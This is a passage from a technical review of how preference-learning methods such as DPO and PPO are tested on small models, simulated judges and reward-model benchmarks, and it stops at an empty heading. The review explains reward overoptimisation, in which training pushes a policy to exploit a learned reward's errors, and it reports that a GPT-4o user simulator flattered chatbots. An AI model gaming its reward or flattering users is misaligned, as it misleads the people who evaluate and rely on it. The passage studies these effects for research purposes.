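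TL;DR also tests whether a reward model can judge summaries from unfamiliar sources. The training comparisons come from 47 pairings of models or other sources of summaries, while the validation comparisons come from 241. This makes the validation score a good measure of generalisation and partly explains why accuracy is lower in validation than in training. However, TL;DR requires much more computation. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100 GPUs, and for PPO with their largest model they had to move the reference model and the reward model out of GPU memory.

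### From a bandit to a language model

Tajwar and colleagues built a sequence of tasks instead of just one. They wanted to know when it helps to train on fresh outputs from the current policy, and when it helps to lower the probability of rejected outputs. They suspected that both answers depend on how often the reference model already produces good outputs.

Their first task was a bandit, a problem in which the learner makes one choice and immediately receives a reward. The prompt was a single token from a vocabulary of 100, the response was ten tokens, and the reward was the average of the tokens' known scores. The reference model favoured tokens around number 15. One reward function peaked at token 70, which the reference model seldom produced, and another peaked at token 20. The policy had only 0.9 million parameters and ran on an ordinary processor. Fresh outputs sped up learning with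 both rewards, but stale outputs did much more damage when the reward peaked at the more distant token 70.

The next tasks used language models and based the reward on output length. The experimenters now trained the policy against a learned reward model and tracked the actual length. One task rewarded outputs that were as short as possible, and another rewarded outputs close to the average of 203 tokens. A third also rewarded short outputs, but the experimenters skewed its preference data by truncating 95 per cent of the responses to random, mostly short lengths. The results followed the same pattern as in the bandit task. Fresh outputs helped in the two tasks that rewarded short outputs, where the reference model rarely wrote good ones, and made little difference in the task that rewarded average length.

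The last step used general instructions. The team trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference learning, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several language models. Fresh outputs again improved results on AlpacaFarm, and DPO beat supervised training on preferred outputs in both settings. At this stage, a separate reward model scored the outputs, so the results were no longer measured against an exact true reward.

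The sequence worked because the small tasks showed both which method did better and under what condition. Experimenters can test on a larger model the prediction that fresh outputs help when good outputs are rare. With only a ranking of methods from the bandit, they would have had much less basis for predicting where the same result would hold.

Small changes to a toy task can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the ten-token bandit, IPO, a close relative of DPO, beat supervised training on the best of several sampled responses. When the team shortened the response to one token and placed the reward peak among responses the reference model often produces, the supervised method won. They suggest that it works well when there are very few possible responses. An experimenter who had tried only the one-token version would have concluded that the supervised method was the one to scale up.

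DPO also behaved differently in the two large settings. On AlpacaFarm, it lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. On UltraFeedback, it raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. The team attributes this difference to UltraFeedback's more distinct responses and a more capable model, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations because the data and the model changed together.

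The table below compares the tasks. The costs come from different machines and methods, so they indicate only the scale.

| Task | True reward | Output length | Cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Exact formula | 10 tokens | 0.1 to 1.7 hours per run on a processor | Anything that depends on language or on errors in a learned reward |
| Length tasks | Exact token count | Up to 256 tokens | 0.1 to 15.5 hours per run on one A40 GPU | Whether the text is any good, since an empty answer can earn the top score |
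| IMDb sentiment | Classifier's score, by definition | Short, such as 32 tokens in *dFlowGRPO* | 22 runs of a 774-million-parameter model for one frontier, with no human labels | Accuracy, usefulness and the handling of disagreement between judges |
| TL;DR summaries | None that a program can compute | Mostly 24 to 48 tokens | Eight H100 GPUs for Huang and colleagues; about 320 GPU-days for the largest model of Stiennon and colleagues | Long answers, conversation and the full range of instructions |

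### What a win on IMDb is worth

Many later papers claim to improve on DPO, often with experiments on IMDb. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims better performance on IMDb and two dialogue benchmarks. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) reports that its method, ODPO, produced more positive reviews than DPO at each of three dataset sizes, without moving too far from the reference model. *SparsePO* (2024), which gives different weights to different tokens, claims to consistently beat strong baselines across several tasks and domains.

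Such claims can't be combined into a ranking of methods. ODPO's experiment followed the one by Rafailov and colleagues but used a different sentiment classifier, so it had a different true reward. ODPO also received more information than DPO, because it used the difference between two completions' scores as well as which one scored higher. That is a legitimate way to use known rewards, but the result can't show how much of the gain would remain with human labels that record only a choice.

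Winning on IMDb shows that a method can raise a smooth, well-defined score without moving far from the reference model. This is hard to do, as PPO did poorly even with the true reward. The ranking of DPO and PPO also carried over to Reddit summaries, where GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent. This win was much less decisive than the one on IMDb, where DPO beat PPO at every KL.

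The IMDb task can miss serious problems, as another method in that comparison shows. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of preferred outputs and lowers that of rejected ones, without DPO's safeguards against going too far. Rafailov and colleagues included it in the IMDb experiment but dropped it from summarisation and dialogue because it produced mostly meaningless text there. One of its Reddit summaries is little more than the word "when" repeated. A few words of praise can be enough for a high score from a sentiment classifier, but a summary has to reflect a whole post, so a method that damages the model's language ability has far more opportunity to fail.

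Good outputs are also common on IMDb. The text generator in *dFlowGRPO* matched the requested sentiment 60 per cent of the time before any preference training. Results from Tajwar and colleagues suggest that fresh outputs help least when good outputs are already common, so tests on IMDb may understate the benefit of methods that search for rare good answers.

Another weakness of noiseless labels is that they don't test how well a method tolerates labeling errors. The completion with the higher probability is always preferred, whether the classifier gives the two completions probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 or 0.90 and 0.10. A method that assumes every label is correct is therefore never penalized for doing so. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by converting the classifier's probabilities to log odds and feeding them into the Bradley–Terry formula. Completions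 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 have odds of 9 and 1.5, so a judge would choose the first about six times in seven. The experimenter still knows the true reward but can now draw labels that are sometimes wrong.

That paper needed a known true reward because the experiment was about estimating preferences and IMDb has no human preference labels. Other recent papers kept the dataset but changed the reward to include the problem their method addresses. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trained a small GPT-2 to write reviews that are both positive and long, because its method is meant to balance competing goals. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) is about groups with different tastes, so it simulated a majority that cares only about brevity and a minority whose score is 70 per cent sentiment and 30 per cent brevity. *dFlowGRPO* used IMDb to check that its method worked on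 a second base model, and added a reward for varied vocabulary to discourage repetition. These changes make the task a better match for each paper's claim, although each group of judges is still simulated by a formula, which makes its preferences perfectly consistent.

Larger models don't remove these limits. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) ran the task on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and compared its method with DPO by plotting reward margin, the gap in learned reward between preferred and rejected outputs. A growing margin is weak evidence of better text. In the AlpacaFarm experiment by Tajwar and colleagues, DPO widened the gap between the two responses while making both less likely, and the freed probability went to other responses that might be good or bad. On IMDb, an experimenter can instead sample new reviews and score them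 with the classifier.

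## Replacing human judgement with simulated judges and reward-model tests

A program can score every review in the IMDb task exactly, but nobody can score answers to open-ended questions that way, so someone has to compare them. Paid comparisons cost the same however small the model is. To avoid paying for them, experimenters can have a program or a language model judge the answers. If they only want to choose a reward model, they can also test each candidate on a fixed set of labelled answers, without training a policy on that reward model. Both shortcuts are usually reported with an agreement figure, such as 65 per cent agreement with human labellers, but that figure alone is a poor guide to whether the experiment will pick the right method.

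### Thirteen judges and deliberate mistakes

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulator behind the benchmark that Tajwar and colleagues later used. The task is to answer single instructions, such as a request to discuss the causes of the Great Depression. Every method starts from the same model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. That model writes two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and a simulated judge picks the better one.

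The judge is a pool of thirteen simulated judges. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, and their prompts vary in format and in the number of worked examples. One GPT-4 judge is prompted to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. The models tended to favour whichever answer came first, so Dubois and colleagues shuffled the order.

They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. To do this, the program picks a random label for half the pairs, which is the opposite of the model's label half the time, and sends only the other half to a paid model. This halves the price from $12 to $6 per 1,000 labels, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

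The pool imitates disagreement between people, and the flips imitate one person's inconsistency. To measure this variability, Dubois and colleagues counted how often a single judgement contradicted the majority of three others. The rate was 35 per cent for people, 26 per cent for the pool before the flips, 43 per cent for the pool after them, and 10 per cent for a single GPT-4 prompt with no randomness.

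A single prompt looks like a better judge than the pool by the usual standard, agreement with the majority of three human labellers. The best GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority on 68 per cent of pairs. Before the flips, the pool agreed on 65 per cent, about as often as another human did (66 per cent). Flipping a quarter of the labels should lower the pool's agreement to about 57.5 per cent (0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 35), so the simulator's training labels are deliberately worse than the best ones available at that price.

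### Training every method twice

To test whether the simulator can be used to pick the right methods, Dubois and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice. In one version, they trained a model with each method on simulated labels, and the pool of simulated judges, this time without label flips, compared each model's answers with Davinci003's on 805 instructions. In the other, crowdworkers supplied the training labels, for about $3,000, and judged the finished models, for $242 each.

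Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers selected this way. Binary FeedME uses no reward model and fine-tunes on the preferred answer from each pair. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each system won against Davinci003, plus or minus about 1.7 percentage points.

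| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings match, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. It was 0.98 across all the systems with both results. That figure includes systems that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA model, which are so strong or so weak that almost any judge would rank them correctly. For the six systems in the table it was 0.94, and the rankings differ only in the order of the two models that had seen no preferences.

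This is good evidence, but there isn't much of it. Only four of the six methods learn from preferences, and random guessing would order four methods correctly one time in 24. Two more methods did so badly in development that they had no human trial, and DPO had none either. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8 per cent in simulation, so the experiment can't show whether the simulator would correctly order the two methods researchers most often want to compare.

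The sizes of the gains carried over less well than the ranking of the methods. PPO gained about 10 points over the starting model in simulation and 11 with people. Expert iteration gained about 5 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, which is within the margin of error. The best KL coefficient (the β of the training objective) rose tenfold, from 0.002 with simulated labels to 0.02 with human ones. The right value depends on the scale of the learned reward and on when training stops, so a researcher who moves to human labels should expect to tune it again.

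### A judge that was too consistent

With human labels, optimising a method harder against its reward model, through more PPO steps or a larger n in best-of-n, raised the win rate up to a point and then lowered it. This is reward overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The noisy pool of simulated judges reproduced this pattern. When Dubois and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a single GPT-4 prompt as the judge, the win rate didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result. A researcher who relied on that judge would have picked the wrong method and optimised it for too long.

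This is likely because a reward model can learn to imitate a consistent judge almost perfectly, which leaves the policy few errors to exploit, while human inconsistency makes the reward model worse. A follow-up with best-of-n sampling showed that the random flips mattered most. The decline disappeared when the team kept all thirteen judges but removed the flips, and some decline seemed to return when they added flips to the single GPT-4 prompt.

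The team chose the 25 per cent rate by trying 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent and taking the lowest that produced a decline, not by measuring human error. The simulator's decline therefore matches the human data partly because the rate was chosen to produce one. Another task or a larger reward model may need a different rate. Anyone who uses the simulator can, with little extra effort, rerun the main comparison at two or three noise levels and distrust a ranking that changes between them.

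Labels from the noisy pool were good for comparing methods but bad for training a model for people to use. When people judged the answers, PPO trained on the noisy pool won 43 per cent of comparisons, slightly fewer than the 44 per cent won by the model it started from. PPO trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50 per cent, and PPO trained on human labels won 55 per cent. The team recommends using the noisy pool to choose a method and a single consistent judge to train a model that people will use straight away.

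### Scripted teachers with known faults

Robot-control researchers had faced the same problem earlier. Christiano and colleagues' synthetic judge made no mistakes, and error-free judges like it became a common way to test new methods. *B-Pref* (2021) argues that real people are never this reliable. Its benchmark combines walking and object-handling tasks from two robot simulators with simulated teachers that show various human-like irrationalities. It scores algorithms on both performance and robustness to these irrationalities.

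*RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, gives exact definitions of three scripted teachers:

- The oracle prefers the clip with the larger total true reward.
- The "equal" teacher does the same unless the two totals are close, in which case it splits its label evenly between the clips. Two clips count as close if they differ by less than 10 per cent of what the current policy earns, on average, in a clip of that length.
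- The "mistake" teacher gives the oracle's answer but flips it with a fixed probability.

Suppose a robot currently earns 500 points over 1,000 steps and each clip lasts 50 steps. The average clip is then worth 25 points, and the "equal" teacher calls two clips a tie if their scores differ by less than 2.5 points. This threshold rises as the robot improves, so the teacher doesn't become more sensitive to differences relative to the average clip's score.

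With scripted teachers, an experimenter can switch on one fault at a time and measure how much it lowers the true reward. This is much harder with GPT-4, whose mistakes come in an unknown mixture. But the scripts are crude. The "mistake" teacher and AlpacaFarm's random flipping get obvious comparisons wrong as often as close ones, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people err mainly on close ones. A method that withstands random flips may still fail when the errors follow a pattern.

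### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A simple calculation shows how a judge that is often wrong can still rank methods correctly. Suppose method A gives the better answer on 55 per cent of prompts and method B on the other 45 per cent. The judge picks the better answer with probability q whichever method wrote it. If w is A's true win rate, then

observed win rate = 0.5 + (2q − 1)(w − 0.5)

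With q = 0.65 and w = 0.55, the observed win rate is 51.5 per cent, so A's lead over 50 per cent shrinks from 5 points to 1.5. Using more prompts compensates for this. With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and the judge would rank A first about 80 per cent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. This judge needs about eleven times as many comparisons as a perfect judge for the same certainty.

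Now take a judge with a length bias. In a fifth of comparisons it picks the longer answer regardless of content, and in the rest it is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose that B's answer is longer on 80 per cent of prompts and that length is unrelated to quality. This judge is also right on about 65 per cent of single comparisons, but A now wins only 45.6 per cent of them (0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 20), so the judge ranks the worse method first. Adding prompts makes this error more likely. B comes out ahead more than 99 per cent of the time with 805 prompts, and is almost certain to with 10,000. If A and B wrote answers of similar length, A would win 51.6 per cent of comparisons and the same judge would rank the two methods correctly.

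The judge's errors therefore matter most if they favour one method over another, and an agreement rate for single items can't show whether they do. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared language-model judges with thousands of human votes on answers from 20 chatbots. Gemini 1.5 Pro with one prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another agreed with the voters almost equally often, but Gemini's ranking of the chatbots was much closer to the voters'. Claude did about as well as Gemini when given Gemini's prompt, so the prompt seems to have caused much of the difference.

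| Judge | Agreement on single comparisons | Agreement on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pool without flips (Dubois and colleagues) | 65% | Spearman 0.94 for six systems |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Frick and colleagues) | 65.7% | Spearman 0.97 for 20 chatbots |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second prompt (Frick and colleagues) | 65.3% | Spearman 0.85 for 20 chatbots |

The gap between items and rankings is even wider in a recent test of simulated users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was the same model trained with DPO on many people's pooled preferences, and the third was trained with DPO that also learned each participant's own preferences. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt. GPT-4o then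 simulated each participant, using the profile the person had written two years earlier.

GPT-4o ranked the real person's conversations in one condition, and held and ranked its own in the other. Kirk and colleagues estimated each chatbot's overall strength from the human rankings and from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 in the first condition and 0.98 in the second.

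Individual rankings matched far less well. Kirk and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 for random ones. It averaged 0.22 when GPT-4o read the person's own conversations and 0.11 when it had conversations of its own. This means GPT-4o and the person agreed on about 61 and 56 per cent of pairs of chatbots, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite out of four in 40 and 32 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but participants' rankings matched their own numerical ratings more closely, with the same favourite 69 per cent of the time and an average τ of 0.57.

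The high correlations cover only four chatbots, two of them clearly better than the others, which makes a correlation near 1 easier to reach. When GPT-4o read the human conversations, it ranked pooled DPO above personalised DPO, the reverse of the human order, despite a correlation of 0.99. The human gap was small and not statistically significant in the final rankings, but the developer of a personalised method would want to know whether it improves on the pooled one.

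When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot listed first as the best in 45 per cent of trials and the one listed last in only 7 per cent, while people mildly preferred the last position. This very large error did little harm because Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so every chatbot benefited from the first position about equally often. If a script had always listed the new method first, the judge would have ranked it best almost regardless of its quality.

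Shuffling can't remove a length bias, because length is a property of the answer itself. Preference training also tends to make answers longer, and this link between method and length is what reverses the ranking in the calculation above. In AlpacaFarm's experiment, 40 steps of PPO on human labels raised the average answer length from 278 to 683 characters. In *PRISM-X*, the two DPO models also wrote longer answers than the others. Their advantage shrank considerably once the analysis took length into account, although personalised DPO kept a significant lead.

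People share the simulated judges' bias towards longer answers, so the right remedy depends on the experimenter's aim. AlpacaFarm's human labellers preferred the longer answer 62 per cent of the time and its simulated judges 64 per cent. In *PRISM-X*, 100 extra characters raised the odds of first place by about 15 per cent, with no clear difference between people and GPT-4o. A judge with the same preference for longer answers as people is accurate if the experimenter wants to predict what people will choose. But an experimenter who wants answers that are better at the same length needs to control for length even when people do the judging, because their rankings are biased too.

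Simulated users also converse differently from real ones. Real participants raised abortion and immigration, but GPT-4o rarely did and stuck to safe topics such as remote work. Its messages were polished, wordy and full of praise for the chatbot. It averaged 3.4 on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, against 1.2 for people, and the chatbots' replies changed in response. A method meant to curb flattery over several turns would therefore face a different problem in simulation than with people. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple, widely used way of simulating users and that newer simulators may do better.

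Random errors also do more harm in training labels than in a final evaluation. An evaluation averages over hundreds of prompts, so mistakes in both directions cancel. A reward model learns some of the mistakes in its limited set of labels, and training then pushes the policy towards outputs that those mistakes favour. This is why AlpacaFarm's label flips could change how far a method could safely optimise without changing the ranking of finished models.

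### Testing a reward model without training a policy

Researchers often pick a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Measuring this takes minutes, but the real test is to train a policy on the reward model and ask people to judge the result. Frick and colleagues did both to see which quick measurements predict people's judgements.

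The Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The second contains 2,555 questions with answers that a program can check, drawn from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and exact instruction-following. Each question comes with 32 answers from the same model, much as a policy would produce during training. Together, the two parts have twelve metrics and twelve domains. Some metrics measure the reward model's accuracy on single pairs. Others measure how well it ranks the 20 chatbots, how well its confidence matches the evidence, or how good an answer it picks as the number of candidates grows.

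For the full test, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred output, and a randomly chosen one became the rejected output. The researchers then used DPO to train nine copies of Llama, one for each reward model. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where these and three unmodified Llama models received 12,190 votes.

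Accuracy on the human votes predicted the outcome best, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). A reward model's score on its weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average score, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This makes sense if the policy exploits whatever the reward model judges badly. Accuracy on the checkable questions also predicted the outcome, but less well than accuracy on the votes. Mathematics was the most useful single subject. The metrics for ranking the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the outcome.

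Simulated judges and reward models do different jobs, which would explain why that last result seems to conflict with the findings on simulated judges. A judge that evaluates finished models only has to get the averages right. A reward model has to choose between answers from the same policy, and each choice becomes a training signal. It may correctly rank GPT-4 above a weaker chatbot on average and still fail to identify the best of 16 answers from one Llama model. Frick and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that accuracy measures performance at a finer grain than the ranking metrics do.

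With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The reported 0.77 is also the highest from many combinations of metric and domain, which inflates it. The nine policies were close together, with Arena scores from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of about 10 points. The original Llama scored 1178, and four of the reward models produced policies that were no better. One of those four was Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest of the nine, so even a large reward model needs to be tested.

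Scores on RewardBench, an older and widely used set of answer pairs, correlated negatively with the outcome in this experiment. The nine models were among the best on that benchmark, so the differences between their scores may have had little to do with what Arena voters want.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled experiment without human judges. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, each on data with a different share of flipped labels. Each of the ten took a turn as the true reward while the other nine stood in for flawed reward models, which gave 90 combinations. For each one the team trained a policy on the flawed reward and another on the true reward, and calculated what fraction of the possible gain the first had achieved:

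fraction achieved = (true reward after training on the flawed model − starting reward) / (true reward after training on the true reward − starting reward)

Accuracy correlated with this fraction, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, though reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to different results. The prompts and answers came from RewardBench, which did poorly in the Arena experiment. It may have done better here because the same true reward was used to label the test pairs and score the final policy, whereas a benchmark's human labellers and the eventual users can want different things. All ten reward models also shared one base model and differed mainly in label noise, so accuracy was probably a better predictor than it would be for reward models from different developers.

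Wen and colleagues then looked for better measurements and found that rating five answers to each prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.69 with the best metric. When they held the number of pairwise comparisons fixed, the extra answers still helped with best-of-n but made little difference with PPO. Testing on answers from the policy's own starting model was not consistently better than testing on answers from other models. For PPO, testing on pairs with an excellent preferred answer and an average rejected one helped more, because PPO soon produces good answers and the reward model then has to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

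*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user questions that had not appeared in other tests. The reward model usually has to pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the old version. A new category covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the differences among the right ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would teach a policy to answer only "red".

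Malik and colleagues report that reward models' scores on their test correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but they claim only that the scores are a helpful signal for PPO. They also found that performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Choosing the top-scoring reward model may therefore produce a worse policy than choosing a lower-scoring one from the policy's own family.

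### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such failures. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes, reinforcement learning has little signal to learn from, even when the model ranks those outputs perfectly. The paper proves that low reward variance under the starting policy makes both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure their variance.

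When training is limited, a less accurate reward model can produce a better policy. For example, a policy might write three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Reward model A scores them 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, which ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 2 and 1, which ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. In the first small step of basic policy-gradient training, the true reward rises 50 times as fast with B, because B scores the worst answer well below the other two. With enough training, the policy trained with A would overtake the one trained with B, which ends up favouring the second-best answer.

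Multiplying all of A's scores by 100 would fix this toy case, and many training programs do rescale rewards. But a single factor for the whole dataset can't help if the scores are well spread on some prompts and nearly flat on others. Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that clearly separates a weak model's answers may give a stronger model's answers nearly equal scores. No reward model is therefore best for every starting policy, and a leaderboard that tests reward models without any policy can't account for this.

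The argument applies less directly to Frick and colleagues' Arena experiment, where the reward models only sorted answers into preferred and rejected, and DPO did not use the size of the gap between scores. That may be one reason accuracy predicted DPO results better than PPO results, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

An experimenter can check both properties with a small test before a PPO run. The policy writes several answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the intended task, the reward model scores them, and people or a trusted judge label a sample of pairs. Accuracy on those pairs and the spread of scores on each prompt are enough to rule out reward models that can't distinguish between the policy's own answers. The correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 are too weak to identify the best of the rest, so the last two or three candidates each need a short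 training run.

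## Choosing the small model and tuning its settings

The outcome of a small comparison depends on the proxy model and its hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter fixes before training. The most important hyperparameter is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. Every method looks equally poor if the model is too weak, and a worse method can score higher if the settings suit it better.

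### Family, size and training data

The proxy model should normally come from the same family as the target. Models in a family usually share a tokeniser, an architecture and much of their training data, so if a method behaves differently on the larger model, size is the most likely reason. Moving from a small GPT-2 to a large Llama changes the tokeniser, architecture and training data as well as the size.

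The model family should also come in several sizes. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with DPO. The best learning rate rose from the 0.6 to the 1.7 billion model, then fell as the models grew further. If they had tested only two sizes, they would have seen either a rise or a fall, depending on the pair.

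If a model's training data is known, an experimenter can check for contamination, which is the presence of test material in the pretraining text. The Pythia models, for example, were trained on the Pile, a documented collection that can be searched for the test prompts and reference answers. Contamination distorts comparisons between methods less than it distorts absolute scores, because every method starts from the same model. But a reference model that has memorised good answers leaves little to improve, and a method that only makes the model repeat memorised text can seem to have learned a preference.

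### When every method sits at the floor

If a model never writes a good answer, preference training has nothing to reinforce, so all methods score near the bottom and their order is mostly noise. Mahadik and colleagues had two language models judge the same nine combinations of DPO settings at each model size. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the two judges' rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion, the correlation was −0.27, which is consistent with no agreement when only nine items are ranked. The answers at that size may have been too similar to tell apart, and the researchers caution against choosing settings on very small models.

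Parameter count is only a rough guide to this floor. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran PPO on five Pythia and SmolLM2 models of 70 to 410 million parameters, each with children's stories, news and Wikipedia text. They measured fluency by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Every gain in learned reward above 0.2 came from a model with a perplexity below 20 before PPO. Pythia-410M had a perplexity of 6.5 on the stories, where PPO helped it most, and 25.4 on Wikipedia text, where PPO made it significantly worse.

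But fluency wasn't enough. Eight of the fifteen combinations of model and text were below the threshold of 20, but only three of those eight improved significantly, and the three news combinations in that group didn't improve at all. The threshold also comes from the same fifteen results it explains, and only the learned reward measured improvement in preference. An experimenter can test for a floor more directly by sampling, say, 16 answers to each prompt from the reference model and scoring them. If the best of the 16 is hardly better than a typical one, the model is too weak for the task, or the task is too easy for it.

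Very small models can also need repairs that larger ones don't. Haque and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small pair of matrices, called an adapter, that is added to them. They then dealt with three failures:

- Some library code silently froze the adapter when PPO began, so the program calculated rewards and losses but the policy never changed. They merged the trained adapter into the model and attached a new one.
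- In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, a low-precision number format could push PPO's probability ratios above a million in the first few steps. They switched to a more precise format.
- Extreme rewards could drive the policy into incoherent text. They rescaled and clipped the rewards, skipped batches with large probability ratios, and restored earlier weights after numerical errors.

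The frozen adapter is a software fault that has little to do with model size, but the other repairs may be needed only for very small models. The only ablation used Pythia-70M on stories, where the full set of repairs prevented a crash but the reward still didn't rise. This gives no evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model needs them. Clipping rewards could hold back a model that would train well without it, so a team that moves to a larger model should try removing each repair.

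### Why identical settings are unfair

Haque and colleagues used the same training hyperparameters for all fifteen combinations, apart from a larger adapter for larger models, to isolate the effects of model and text. Identical settings can bias a comparison between methods, though experimenters often use them because they look fair. If method A works best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and method B at 10⁻⁷, comparing them at 10⁻⁶ runs B at ten times its best rate.

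*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* measured this problem in pretraining by comparing 23 data recipes, which are ways of selecting, filtering and mixing text. Wang and colleagues trained small models on each recipe with the same settings, then trained larger models with settings tuned separately for each recipe, as a team would before a real release. At standard learning rates, the small models' rankings of the recipes had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from a tuned GPT2-Large.

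Wang and colleagues found that a small change in learning rate could reverse which of two datasets performed better. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on a filtered web collection and on a version deduplicated more strictly. At the lower rate, the original collection did better on both validation loss and the average of five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both.

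They explain this with a Taylor expansion of a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, v the gradient of the validation loss, H the matrix of the validation loss's second derivatives, and η the learning rate. One step changes the validation loss by about

−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how strongly the training data pushes the model towards lower validation loss. The second measures how much of that benefit is lost to curvature, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose v · g is 1 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 10 for A and 2 for B. At η = 0.01, training on A lowers the loss more (0.0095 versus 0.0079 for B). At η = 0.1, training on B lowers it more (0.07 versus 0.05 for A).

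The paper's remedy is to train the small models at a tiny learning rate, one or two orders of magnitude below the usual value, where the first term dominates. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ (the paper gives both) instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the rank correlation between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a tuned Pythia-1B rose above 0.95. At low rates, small models from three families all reached correlations above 0.92 with GPT2-Large.

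The expansion explains why rankings flip, but not why the dataset that ranks first at a tiny rate should also be best after tuning. In the example above, A ranks first at a tiny rate, even though the best rate for A lowers the loss by 0.05 and the best rate for B lowers it by 0.16. Support for the remedy therefore comes from the measured correlations and from a proof for random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which only the last layer learns.

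### How many settings to try

The alternative is to tune every candidate, and small models need more tuning than most experimenters give them. Lourie and colleagues tested how many random combinations of settings they had to try per model size to find a scaling law. With 4 or 16 they couldn't see one at all, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. If a share p of combinations is good, the chance that k random tries include at least one of them is

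1 − (1 − p)^k

For the 4-million-parameter model, this is 28 per cent with 4 tries and 73 per cent with 16. Reaching 95 per cent takes 37 tries, compared with 10 for the 134-million-parameter model.

Too little tuning can easily make one method look better than another by luck. Suppose two equally good methods each get four random tries on the smallest model. The chance that exactly one finds a good setting, and therefore looks better, is 2 × 0.28 × 0.72, or about 40 per cent.

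### What carries over to preference learning

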